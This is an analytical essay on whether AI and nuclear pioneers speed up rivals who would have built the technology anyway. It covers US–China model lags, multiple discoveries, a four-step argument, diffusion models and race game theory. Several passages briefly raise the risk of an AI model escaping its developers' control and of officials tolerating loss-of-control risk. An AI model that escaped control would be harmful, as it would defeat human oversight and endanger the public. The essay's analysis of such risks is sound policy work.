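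The choice of skill can change the measured lag more than the choice between public and private tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on July 16, 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites and apps, in tests run by the evaluator Arena. On that one skill, the Chinese lag had disappeared. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was a week old at the time and Fable 5 was 37 days old, but argues that such results do not settle whether Chinese models have caught up.

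A week later, the two governments published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation of the same model. In the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. In a test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models ran code of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 was still clearly better than GLM-5.2, then a month old. The evaluation does not give the lag in months, and UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary.

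### Models nobody outside has tested

Evaluators can test only the models they have access to. Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the gap because leading closed companies do not always release their most capable models, for safety, competitive or business reasons. Followers may hold models back too, but a developer that competes by giving its weights away has less to gain from waiting.

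Leaders may also finish a model well before they release it, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. Kimi K2.5 came nine months after o3's release and 13 months after its announcement.

Followers also delay releases. In August 2026, Z.ai said it would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If the leader and follower wait equally long between finishing a model and releasing it, the time between their releases accurately measures how far the follower trails. It understates the lag if the leader waits longer, as OpenAI did with o3.

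### From months to the length of a task

Is four months a lot? That depends on how fast the leaders are improving. METR measures this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the follower is on the same path as the leader but some months behind, then:

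follower's time horizon ÷ leader's time horizon = 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

A follower that is 3.6 months behind can therefore handle tasks half as long as the leader can. The table shows the result for other lags, and how long a task the follower could handle if the leader could handle 20-hour tasks. The last column uses a slower doubling time of five months, roughly the pace that Ho and colleagues found in late 2025.

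| Lag | Share of leader's task length, doubling every 3.6 months | If the leader manages 20 hours | Share, doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 56% | 11 hours | 66% |
| 4 months | 46% | 9 hours | 57% |
| 7 months | 26% | 5 hours | 38% |
| 10 months | 15% | 3 hours | 25% |

An estimated lag of four months thus means that followers can do tasks about half as long as the leaders can, while an estimate of seven months means only about a quarter as long. A follower whose lag stays constant can still fall further behind in what it can do. At seven months, the length of the tasks it can do drops from 38 to 26 percent of the leaders' when the doubling time for task length shortens from five months to 3.6.

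The index offers a rough check. Ho and colleagues found that models' capability scores accounted for 85 percent of the variation in their time horizons on a logarithmic scale. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. The 8-point gap of early 2026 would then be 1.6 doublings, meaning that open models could handle tasks about 33 percent as long as closed ones could. That is much closer to the 32 percent implied by a six-month lag than to the 46 percent implied by a four-month lag, which supports Epoch AI's stricter matching rule.

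These conversions assume that a follower's lag is the same for short tasks and long ones. UK AISI's results suggest otherwise, since GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short exercises and almost seven behind on the long attack. If this is generally true, followers' real shares are lower than a lag measured on short tests implies. The conversions are also based mainly on software tasks, and nobody has shown that they work as well for other kinds of work.

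Every figure here measures how far a follower trails, not how much the leader's work sped it up. CAISI's eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, does not show whether American work made that model arrive any sooner.

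## Independent discovery: when the rival would have arrived anyway

In hundreds of recorded cases, two or more people independently made the same advance. These cases are the best evidence for the claim that the rival would have arrived anyway.

### Discoveries made more than once

The 1922 essay "Are Inventions Inevitable?", by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person made independently, usually within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. The sociologist Robert Merton had counted about 260 of these "multiples" by 1961, according to (Roughly) Daily. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his conclusion that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", which means that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation.

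Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, reviewed 15 of the most famous inventions, from the steam engine to the plastic polypropylene. He found that even these generally came from several inventors at about the same time, from small steps by many people, or both. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their telephone designs at the patent office on the same day. The exceptions Lemley found are mostly lucky accidents, such as penicillin. The main one that was not an accident is the photocopier, which Chester Carlson invented decades before anyone else developed a similar technology.

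If Bell had never worked on the telephone, Gray would probably have produced one at nearly the same time. T(abstain) would then be very close to P, as the same-time version of the no-difference claim requires.

### What the lists leave out

A list of multiples omits every discovery that nobody duplicated, so it can't show how common duplication is. Lemley also cites evidence that 90 to 98 percent of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. But a lawsuit requires two parties with similar inventions, so this figure leaves out unduplicated inventions too.

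Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, observed that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed. That number largely determines how much one team matters. Suppose each team working on a problem has a 10 percent chance of solving it in any year, whatever the others do. With n teams, the average wait for a solution is 1 / (1 − 0.9^n) years.

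| Teams at work | Average wait | Average wait if one team drops out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 years | 1.6 years | About 5 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 years | 5.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 2 | 5.3 years | 10 years | 4.7 years |
| 1 | 10 years | Never | Unlimited |

Two teams that finish in the same month could belong to any of the first three rows. Merton warned that if funders cut the number of teams working on a problem to avoid duplication, the solution could become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

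The lists may also undercount independent discoveries, because teams often stop working on a result once someone else publishes it. Some discoveries that appear only once would otherwise have had a second discoverer a year later. This is a fair point in favor of the no-difference claim, but it makes Merton's conclusion hard to test, because anyone can claim that somebody else would have made any unduplicated discovery.

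Many of the inventors had also learned from the same people. The Wright brothers wrote to the Smithsonian Institution in 1899 for everything it had on flight. Lemley counts the laser among his 15 inventions but concedes that the rival claimants had all worked together. Shared knowledge weakens the no-difference claim only if the pioneer supplied part of it. If two rivals both learned from a third party, either could have dropped out and the other would still have had that knowledge.

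Competitors can speed each other up even if they share nothing. *Lemley Responds* (Lemley, 2011), a reply to critics, describes inventors as "both building on and racing against each other." If fear of losing makes a team work faster, it would have finished later without its rival, so a near tie is partly a result of the race.

Another objection is that simultaneous inventors often had different inventions. IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) accuses Lemley of treating their inventions as interchangeable. A list of simultaneous inventions might, for example, count the Soviet nuclear device of August 1953 and the American Mike test as the same invention, though Mike was about 25 times as powerful.

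Discoveries that were kept secret provide a better test, because they could not have helped later discoverers. Merton used the example of Henry Cavendish, an English scientist who left much of his work unpublished when he died in 1810. By about 1773, Cavendish had established how the force between electric charges weakens with distance. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law about 12 years later, in 1785. Cavendish had also found what is now Ohm's law in 1781, 46 years before Georg Ohm published it in 1827. These rediscoveries support the claim that someone else would eventually have made the discovery, as Merton's theory predicts, but the delays count against the claim that it would have happened at about the same time.

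### Fission in 1939 and 1940

Physicists in France, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union, Japan and the United States were all considering a chain reaction in uranium by 1940. In July 1940, two months after Louis Turner's unpublished prediction of plutonium, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker sent the German army much the same idea.

However, the physicists drew these ideas from the same journals and did not need one another's secrets. German chemists had published the discovery of fission at the turn of 1939, and the Paris group's paper followed that April.

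Physicists also had different ideas of how much uranium a bomb would need. Many thought it would take tons, too much for an aircraft to carry. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a few pounds of the rare isotope uranium-235 would be enough. Their memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD committee. The Farm Hall recordings suggest that Heisenberg may never have done the calculation properly.

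Of the six countries, only the United States built a bomb during the war. German invasions interrupted the French and Soviet work, and the German and Japanese projects failed. Many scientists joined the American project because they feared Germany would otherwise have the bomb first. That fear was reasonable in 1942 but turned out to be wrong. German physicists had the idea of a bomb, but their government never committed the money and industry to build one.

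### How a British report moved the Americans

Even the American program was not fully independent. In the summer of 1941, American officials were still unsure whether uranium would matter in the war. They learned from Britain's MAUD report that a bomb was feasible. The report also gave a weight, a method and a schedule. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, locked the British findings in his safe. Mark Oliphant, a member of the MAUD committee, flew to the United States that August, discovered that Briggs had not shown his colleagues the findings, and began lobbying American physicists himself.

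On October 9 Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, described the British conclusions to Roosevelt, and Roosevelt approved a larger effort. Several American physicists had already been pressing for one, so the British report probably hastened the decision rather than caused it. But the United States, which became the first mover, had itself received evidence from Britain that a bomb was feasible.

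Britain is therefore the best candidate for a country that would have built the bomb anyway. It had done the calculations and decided to go ahead before the Americans did. The MAUD committee expected to have material for a first bomb by the end of 1943, but Britain didn't test one until October 1952. That nine-year gap doesn't show exactly how long Britain would have needed alone, because it sent many of its best scientists to join the American project. Still, a British bomb before 1945 seems very unlikely, because the committee had badly underestimated the work and a country under bombardment had few factories and workers to spare.

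### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A case from October 2026 provides better evidence of independence. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain that OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it with algorithms that take this long:

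2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

The factor multiplying n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 6 | OpenAI releases 722 manuscripts on other problems |
| October 16 | An Anthropic model finds the core algorithm, according to Anthropic |
| October 17 | Date of the first version of OpenAI's preprint |
| October 26 | OpenAI announces its refutation, and Anthropic's paper follows within a day |
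| By October 28 | Two outside researchers have posted simpler proofs |
| November | Two others post an "elementary" refutation |

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says that the model needed no human input and that the company worked "independently and concurrently" with OpenAI. If the paper's date of October 16 is right, OpenAI's October 26 announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, cannot have helped Anthropic. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) dates OpenAI's preprint to October 17, so the two companies seem to have had the result at about the same time.

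Anthropic's and OpenAI's methods also differ. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) defines a broad class of algorithms that contains Anthropic's and finds that OpenAI's lies outside it. A copy would probably have resembled the original more closely.

The main weakness is that the date comes from Anthropic, which disclosed it only after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic posted a full paper and a computer-checked proof within a day. That would once have been strong evidence of earlier work, but it is weaker now that AI models can write papers and formal proofs quickly.

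Anthropic's result may also owe something to OpenAI's earlier work. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes OpenAI's October 6 release of solutions to 372 major open problems, many of them in theoretical computer science, ten days before Anthropic's date. There is no sign that Anthropic's model used any of those manuscripts, but anyone who saw them learned that AI could now solve problems of this kind.

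The simpler proofs are evidence that OpenAI's release sped up other researchers' work. The hypothesis had stood for 27 years. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) already mentioned follow-up proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, who had aimed for simplicity rather than the best possible bound. A month after the announcement, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simpler refutation. These researchers knew the hypothesis was false and had a complete proof to work from, so it is hard to say how much the news helped them and how much the published method did. But it is very unlikely that so many people would have found proofs that autumn without the release.

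The release also prompted several near-simultaneous proposals. Computer scientists needed a replacement for the hypothesis, which they had used to show that many other problems are hard. Brunner and colleagues cite four works that proposed the same weaker hypothesis, and a fifth that introduced it under another name the day after OpenAI's announcement. They then proved it equivalent to one that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt had published in 1990. All five works responded to the same news, though someone compiling a list of multiple discoveries might count them as a fivefold discovery.

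If OpenAI alone had stayed out, Anthropic would probably have published its own proof before long, and other researchers would have lost days or weeks, far less than the six-month speedup Cottier estimated for GPT-3. If both companies had stayed out, the hypothesis might have remained unresolved for years. The claim that a company's work made no difference can therefore be nearly true of each company alone but false of the two together.

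### Close in time but not independent

A month earlier, OpenAI had solved another famous problem in circumstances that look similar, but its work was not independent. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports on its proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. This was one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of open questions in mathematics. OpenAI said it began on September 1, after its researchers heard rumors that two of the problems had been solved. It then ran a new internal model on the rest, using roughly 10,000 agents at a cost of millions of dollars, and announced the proof a week later.

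A rumor that contained no mathematics was enough to start the project, much as Hiroshima had moved Stalin to fund a crash program. OpenAI's model also drew on published work, using an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, according to Scientific American. If the rumored solutions and OpenAI's proof had appeared in the same month with no account of how the work began, they might have looked independent.

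### When independence is credible

Knowing whether a rival already had a funded program helps show whether it would have succeeded just as soon without the pioneer. In 1940 physicists in six countries had ideas about fission, but that was not enough to build a reactor. The program also has to be large enough. In early 1945 the Soviet project had funding but only about a thousand people.

Evidence that a rival would have arrived anyway should date from before the pioneer's disclosure, which can begin with a rumor. Later recollections are weaker evidence because people tend to remember having been close to the discovery themselves.

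Independent discovery also requires that the rival wasn't stuck on an obstacle that the pioneer removed. The table of waiting times assumes that each team's chances are independent of the others'. If ten teams all lack the same idea, or all have governments that doubt the project will work, they may wait as long as a single team would. Once the pioneer gets past the obstacle, they can all succeed soon afterwards, which looks like proof that none of them needed the pioneer.

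| Rival | Funded program before the disclosure | Evidence from before the disclosure | Obstacle the pioneer may have removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, fission bomb | Yes, but small | Scientific papers and government orders | Stalin's reluctance to pay for a crash program |
| Britain, fission bomb | Yes, from 1941 | The MAUD report | Doubt about whether the bomb would work |
| DeepSeek, reasoning model | Yes | Its paper of February 2024 | Doubt about whether the approach would work |
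| Anthropic, refutation of the hypothesis | Yes | Its own later statement | None known |

Anthropic's case comes closest to meeting all three conditions, and its weak point would have been easy to fix. On the day a company finds a result, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but later lets anyone check that the file existed on that date. Joliot's team did something similar in October 1939 by depositing a sealed note on chain reactions with the French Academy of Sciences.

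## Does speeding up rivals defeat the claim?

In most of the cases so far, the pioneer's work probably helped the rival succeed sooner, though how much sooner is uncertain. A builder can admit this and still defend the decision to build, but the strength of that defense depends on which step of the argument the builder relies on.

### The argument in four steps

Written out, the builder's reasoning has two premises and two conclusions:

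1. The rival will have the technology by some date.
2. My building it does not move that date.
3. So by abstaining I would only give up my lead.
4. So my building it adds no danger.

Politicians defend arms exports in much the same way. In July 2002 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, warned that if Britain stops exporting them, "someone else supplies the arms that we supply" (quoted in Butterflies and Wheels, *If I don’t do it somebody else will*). In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument, because those who make it claim that the sale leaves a brutal government's victims no worse off. He thinks it often fails to justify such sales.

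An arms exporter still has an easier case than a pioneer, because rifles already exist and another dealer can deliver similar ones at about the same time. A pioneer makes something nobody has made before, and when a rival can make its own version may depend on what the pioneer reveals.

Premise 1 is the eventual version of the no-difference claim, and premise 2 is the no-effect version. Even if both are true, step 4 doesn't follow. A pioneer that doesn't help its rival still brings the technology into the world earlier by the full lag. During that time, its own bomb could go off by accident, or its AI model could escape control. To reach step 4, the builder needs the same-time version or a reason to think the technology is safe in its own hands.

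| Objection | Step it undermines | Versions it refutes |
|---|---|---|
| The pioneer's help brought the rival's date forward | 2 | No-effect and same-time |
| The pioneer had the technology before anyone else would have | 4 | Same-time |
| The rival would never have built it without the pioneer | 1 and 2 | All three |

The evidence on theft, publication and distillation supports only the objection in the top row. A builder can therefore give up premise 2 and rely on premise 1, arguing that the rival would have succeeded eventually. If the harm will be just as great whenever it comes, delaying it does not reduce it.

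That reply works only if nothing useful happens during the delay, and people can use the time to make the technology safer or to negotiate. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models AI safety research as a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger of every later system. With his numbers, one year of research at the normal rate cuts the later danger to 36 percent of what it would have been. He chose those numbers for illustration, but a delay has some value if safety research works at all.

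### If another pioneer was close behind

A better defense of premise 2 is that the pioneer was replaceable. If it had held back, someone else would soon have succeeded and revealed the same things, so the rival would have lost little.

This reply sets a limit on acceleration. Suppose another pioneer would have succeeded r months later and revealed just as much. Everything the follower learned would then have reached it r months late, so it would have finished at most r months later:

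acceleration ≤ r

When r is a few days, as it may have been for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, premise 2 is nearly true of each company alone. In a summary for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimates r for GPT-3. He thinks that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another developer would have made one of the same discoveries about six months later, with a 90 percent interval of one to 18 months.

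Followers would have waited longer than that to learn of the discovery. Cottier estimates that DeepMind delayed its Gopher paper by nine months, partly to keep a powerful model from spreading. If DeepMind had become the pioneer and been equally cautious, other developers would have learned of the discovery about 15 months late. A less cautious company might have published sooner. In either case, r must be measured up to the replacement's disclosure, because an unannounced discovery doesn't help other developers.

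The replacement may also have needed the pioneer. GPT-3, for example, gave DeepMind's work an extra push. A runner-up that finishes two months behind the pioneer might have taken six months longer without the pioneer, so the observed gap can make the pioneer look more replaceable than it was.

On the other hand, if an AI company abstained by closing, some of its researchers and investors would move to competitors and speed them up. This shortens r, which helps the builder's case. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, studied the equivalent problem for people choosing a job. The simple approach compares what a worker does with what their replacement would have done. Todd rejects it because the replacement leaves another post, which someone else then fills, and so on down a chain.

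### Building in secret

A builder could try to make premise 2 true by hiding the project. A success that nobody hears about gives no rival a reason to invest. Rivals would also have no paper to read and no product to distill, so they could copy the work only by stealing it. The Manhattan Project kept its secret from Germany, whose physicists learned of the bomb from the BBC, but failed to keep it from the Soviet Union.

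Most builders want things that secrecy prevents. A bomb that no enemy knows about cannot deter anyone, and a model that no customer can use earns nothing. Keeping only the methods secret is easier, but rivals learn anyway that the thing can be built. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that OpenAI's release of o1 still gave competitors a confirmed target.

The best candidate for secrecy is an AI model that a company uses only for its own research, because it can be very valuable without anyone outside seeing it. The company must still guard against theft, and Arbel and Tokson consider private companies' networked data centers easier targets than classified nuclear facilities. Companies are also restricting information internally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, no longer requires the company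 to show its complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. This is a sensible precaution, but many people will still know what the reports contain, because at least 200 employees must see them.

Hiding the work also makes it hard for outsiders to check that it is safe. METR found that some of Anthropic's redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what the company wanted to hide.

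Some pioneers can work openly without speeding up their rivals much. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on computer chips. Everyone knows that both work, but the leaders have stayed ahead for decades because rivals lack the factories and practical skill. Premise 2 is more plausible for these technologies than for AI methods, which spread through papers, products and researchers who change jobs.

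### A follower that learns from the leader

Gan's model shows how much can depend on what spreads. In it, a follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. A simplified version needs only three numbers. The leader gains g points of capability a month. The follower gains a points a month by its own work, plus a share d of the gap between them. If the gap is G, it changes each month by:

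g − a − d × G

When the gap is wide, the follower has a lot to learn and catches up quickly. As the gap narrows, it has less to learn and slows down. The gap settles where these effects balance:

G = (g − a) / d

Suppose the leader gains 1.25 points a month, the follower gains 0.75 by its own work, and d is 0.1. The gap settles at 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 points, which the leader covers in four months, so the follower is four months behind. At that distance, the follower gains another 0.5 points a month from the leader, for a total of 1.25, the same as the leader.

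If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn:

| Months after the leader stops | Gap in points | Follower's progress per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.84 |
| 5.1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The leader therefore stays ahead for 5.1 months after stopping, rather than the four months that the lag suggests.

A follower could instead learn nothing from the leader and gain 1.25 points a month by its own work. If it starts 5 points behind, it stays 5 points behind, so from the outside it looks exactly like the follower that depends on the leader.

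| | Follower that learns from the leader | Follower that learns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Lag while the leader continues | 4 months | 4 months |
| Time to gain 15 points if the leader continues | 12 months | 12 months |
| Time to gain 15 points if the leader stops now | 18.4 months | 12 months |
| Acceleration from the leader's further work | 6.4 months | 0 |

Premise 2 is false in the middle column and true in the right-hand one. A steady gap, such as the one between American and Chinese models, is compatible with either. (The figure of 6.4 months counts only what the leader does from now on. Without its past work, the follower would have needed 20 months.)

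A change in the leader's speed would help show whether a follower is learning from the leader. Suppose the leader speeds up to 1.5 points a month. A follower that learns from it falls back until it is 7.5 points, or five months, behind and then keeps pace, while a follower that learns nothing loses another quarter of a point every month, without limit. In practice the test is difficult, because better chips or AI research assistants may speed up both sides.

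#### Who sets the pace?

The model also casts doubt on step 3. If the leader slows from 1.25 points a month to 1, its lead shrinks to 2.5 points, or two and a half months. But the follower then has less to learn, so it also slows by a fifth, to 1 point a month.

Anthropic fears the opposite, arguing in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the world could be less safe. In the model, that happens only if the leader advances more slowly than the 0.75 points a month the follower gains from its own research, for long enough to lose its lead. Gan likewise concludes, in general terms, that a leader never falls behind if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research.

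Anthropic's argument is stronger if other top companies are close behind the leader. Suppose a second American company is 2 points behind. At 1.25 points a month, that is about seven weeks, close to the usual lead among the top companies. If the leader stops and the second company continues, the Chinese follower learns from the second company instead. The follower eventually ends up 2 points lower than it would have been, a delay of only about seven weeks. This is the limit r from before, and it assumes that the second company did not depend on the leader.

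The same example weakens another common reason for building, which is to keep the United States ahead. Once the follower has adjusted, it is 5 points behind the second company, just as it was behind the leader, and the United States still leads by four months. If a company is so replaceable that it has little effect on China's progress, it also does little to keep the United States ahead.

#### Gan's numbers

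In Gan's full model, research speeds up as computing power grows and AI models improve. The follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. On these figures, diffusion initially supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress, which would make premise 2 badly wrong.

But Gan took both figures from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he does not present them as estimates. The result is sensitive to them. In his simpler version with constant speeds, if catching up takes 12 months, the diffusion share is 94 percent for a four-month lag and 58 percent for an eight-month lag. Nobody has yet seen an AI leader stop, so the 12 months is a guess. In one of his alternative cases, a follower keeps pace without any diffusion and catches a halted leader in six months.

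The model is more useful for comparing policies. Halving diffusion, for example by protecting research secrets, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip restrictions might, lengthens it to 13.5 months. Gan doesn't address what either measure would cost or whether it is feasible.

### When each rival cites the other

The follower in Gan's model does its own research at full speed whatever the leader does. Real governments and companies watch their rivals when they decide how hard to try.

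Two countries might each build a weapon only because they expect the other to. Both predictions are correct, but each country is wrong to think that the other would have built one regardless. If both had expected restraint, neither would have built a weapon, and those predictions would have been correct too. A rival's decision to build is therefore poor evidence that it would have built if left alone.

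This objection depends on what the two sides want. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to artificial superintelligence, describes the situation as a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe others will. Advocates of racing usually have something closer to a prisoner's dilemma in mind, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The numbers below rank the outcomes for one country, with 4 the best:

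| Outcome | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| It builds and the rival holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the rival builds | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country is right that the other will build anyway, at least if they choose only once and can't make a binding agreement. Its excuse is then sound, although both would be better off if neither built. In the trust dilemma, each country's decision depends on what it expects the other to do, and a credible promise could change both the expectation and the decision.

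*The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligence belongs in the middle column. The case for racing assumes that whoever has superintelligence could overpower another great power's military. A state that lost control of such a system would face the same threat, so building alone is worse than mutual restraint. The argument will persuade officials only if they believe they could lose control. Those who think the danger is small will still see a prisoner's dilemma.

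*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a different argument against the prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) makes the opponent more likely to race. The hydrogen bomb fits this pattern, since the Soviet government ordered one built less than four weeks after Truman's announcement.

worldspiritsockpuppet, in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, separates the fact that many people are building AI quickly from the claim that speed is in their own interest. The blogger's complaint is that people give up on coordination because they presume the other players to be "immovably committed". Arbel and Tokson make a similar point about governments: each country's spending looks like aggression to the other, which then spends more.

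AI companies also reason this way about one another. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation. Each may be right about what the other would do now, but neither has shown what the other would do if it expected everyone to slow down.

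One solution is a conditional promise, like the one in Anthropic's policy for highly capable models, roughly those that could automate its own research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own work until it can do so. But if every company waits for evidence about all the others, none of them goes first. Starting together avoids that problem. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that when Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September, his main concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

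When rivals react to each other, premise 2 fails even if no design, paper or answer passes between them. Premise 1 can also fail, because a rival that built only out of fear might otherwise never have built at all.

### Is the lead worth the acceleration?

A builder can accept all this and argue that a large lead is worth speeding up rivals slightly. The builder then gives up premise 2, and the question becomes whether the benefits of the lead outweigh the harms of the acceleration. The three dates from the start of the inquiry (the pioneer's success, the rival's success if the pioneer builds, and the rival's success if it abstains) divide the future into three periods.

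| Period | If the pioneer builds | If the pioneer abstains | Value of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead, L months | Only the pioneer has the technology | Nobody has it | v per month |
| The acceleration, A months | Both have it | Nobody has it | −c per month |
| Afterwards | Both have it | Only the rival has it | s in total |

Adding up the last column gives the test. Building is better than abstaining if:

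v × L + s > c × A

v is the value of each month in which the pioneer alone has the technology, and it is negative if the pioneer is likely to cause a disaster with it. c is the harm from each month in which both sides have the technology sooner than they needed to. s is the value of not being without the technology when the rival has it. If premise 2 is true, A is zero and so is the right-hand side, but the builder still has to show that the left-hand side is positive.

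If s is zero, v must be larger than c × A / L. For the follower that learns from the leader, L is 4 months and A is 6.4, so a month of lead must do more than 1.6 times as much good as a month of acceleration does harm. For the follower that learns nothing, any benefit from the lead is enough. Both followers are four months behind, so the decision cannot be made from the lag alone.

GPT-3 shows how wide the uncertainty can be. DeepMind lagged by seven months. The acceleration can be no larger than r, which Cottier estimated at one to 18 months, or longer if the replacement had delayed its announcement. Without such a delay, the ceiling on A / L is between 0.14 and 2.6. If a month of lead did as much good as a month of acceleration did harm, a ceiling of 0.14 favors building, but one of 2.6 leaves the question open.

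#### What the pioneer does with its lead

The value of v depends mostly on the pioneer's plans. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks advocates of racing what they would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China. If they stand by while the rival catches up, they gain very little from the lead. Arbel and Tokson think the only way to win such a race for good would be to disable the competitor permanently, through conquest, destruction or a credible threat of annihilation.

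Amodei's answer is to use the lead to build more carefully, and Anthropic has put a version of this in writing. It promises that if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Since the top companies are usually only weeks apart, the promise may rarely apply, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

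Gan's simulation suggests that such a pause could be very valuable. The chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race at full speed, but 29 percent if the leader instead pauses for 12 months and does safety research. The scenario is deliberately dangerous, so only the comparison between these probabilities is informative.

The comparison also depends on an assumption that bears directly on Gwern's question. Gan's main case assumes that the danger from both countries ends when one of them finishes, perhaps because the winner can protect everyone. For a 24-month pause by both countries, he finds a 7 percent chance of catastrophe under this assumption, and a 79 percent chance if the follower instead carries on to the finish with its own weaker safety work. The leader therefore achieves little by being careful itself unless it can also make the rival safer or stop it.

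#### What it would cost to be without the technology

The Joint Chiefs' case for the hydrogen bomb was almost entirely about s. They thought it intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. York's answer implies that s was small, because the American stock of fission bombs would have kept the country safe until it caught up. An abstainer can often respond later, and it can learn from the rival just as the rival would have learned from it. The size of s depends on how much damage the rival could do before the abstainer responds.

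Fear tends to inflate this number. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The argument of *The Manhattan Trap* is a useful check on such reasoning. A builder that expects the technology to be more powerful should use a larger s, but also a lower v, because it would lose more if its own system escaped control.

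#### The facts the test needs

| Quantity | What the builder has to find out | How well anyone can know it |
|---|---|---|
| L | When the rival would succeed if the pioneer builds | Measurable afterwards, a forecast beforehand |
| A | How much later it would succeed if the pioneer abstained, including whether a replacement was close and whether the rival would still have tried | Only an estimate, usually with a wide range |
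| v | How the pioneer would use its lead, and the chance that its own system causes a disaster | Partly visible in binding commitments and safety records |
| c | How much harm each month of earlier possession by both sides would do | Depends on the rival's intentions and on what people would do with the extra time |
| s | What the rival could do before the abstainer caught up | Depends on existing defenses and the abstainer's own ability to follow |

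The table needs one change for a single company among several. If that company doesn't build, another usually will, so L becomes its lead over the other company, perhaps a few weeks. The claim that others would do it "nearly as fast" is a reason to think that A is small, but it also implies that L is small. The company therefore has to argue that it is safer than its replacement. Anthropic makes that argument in its policy, because it expects responsible developers that fall behind to lose their ability to do safety research. Testing the argument would require comparing Anthropic's precautions with those of the company that would take its place.
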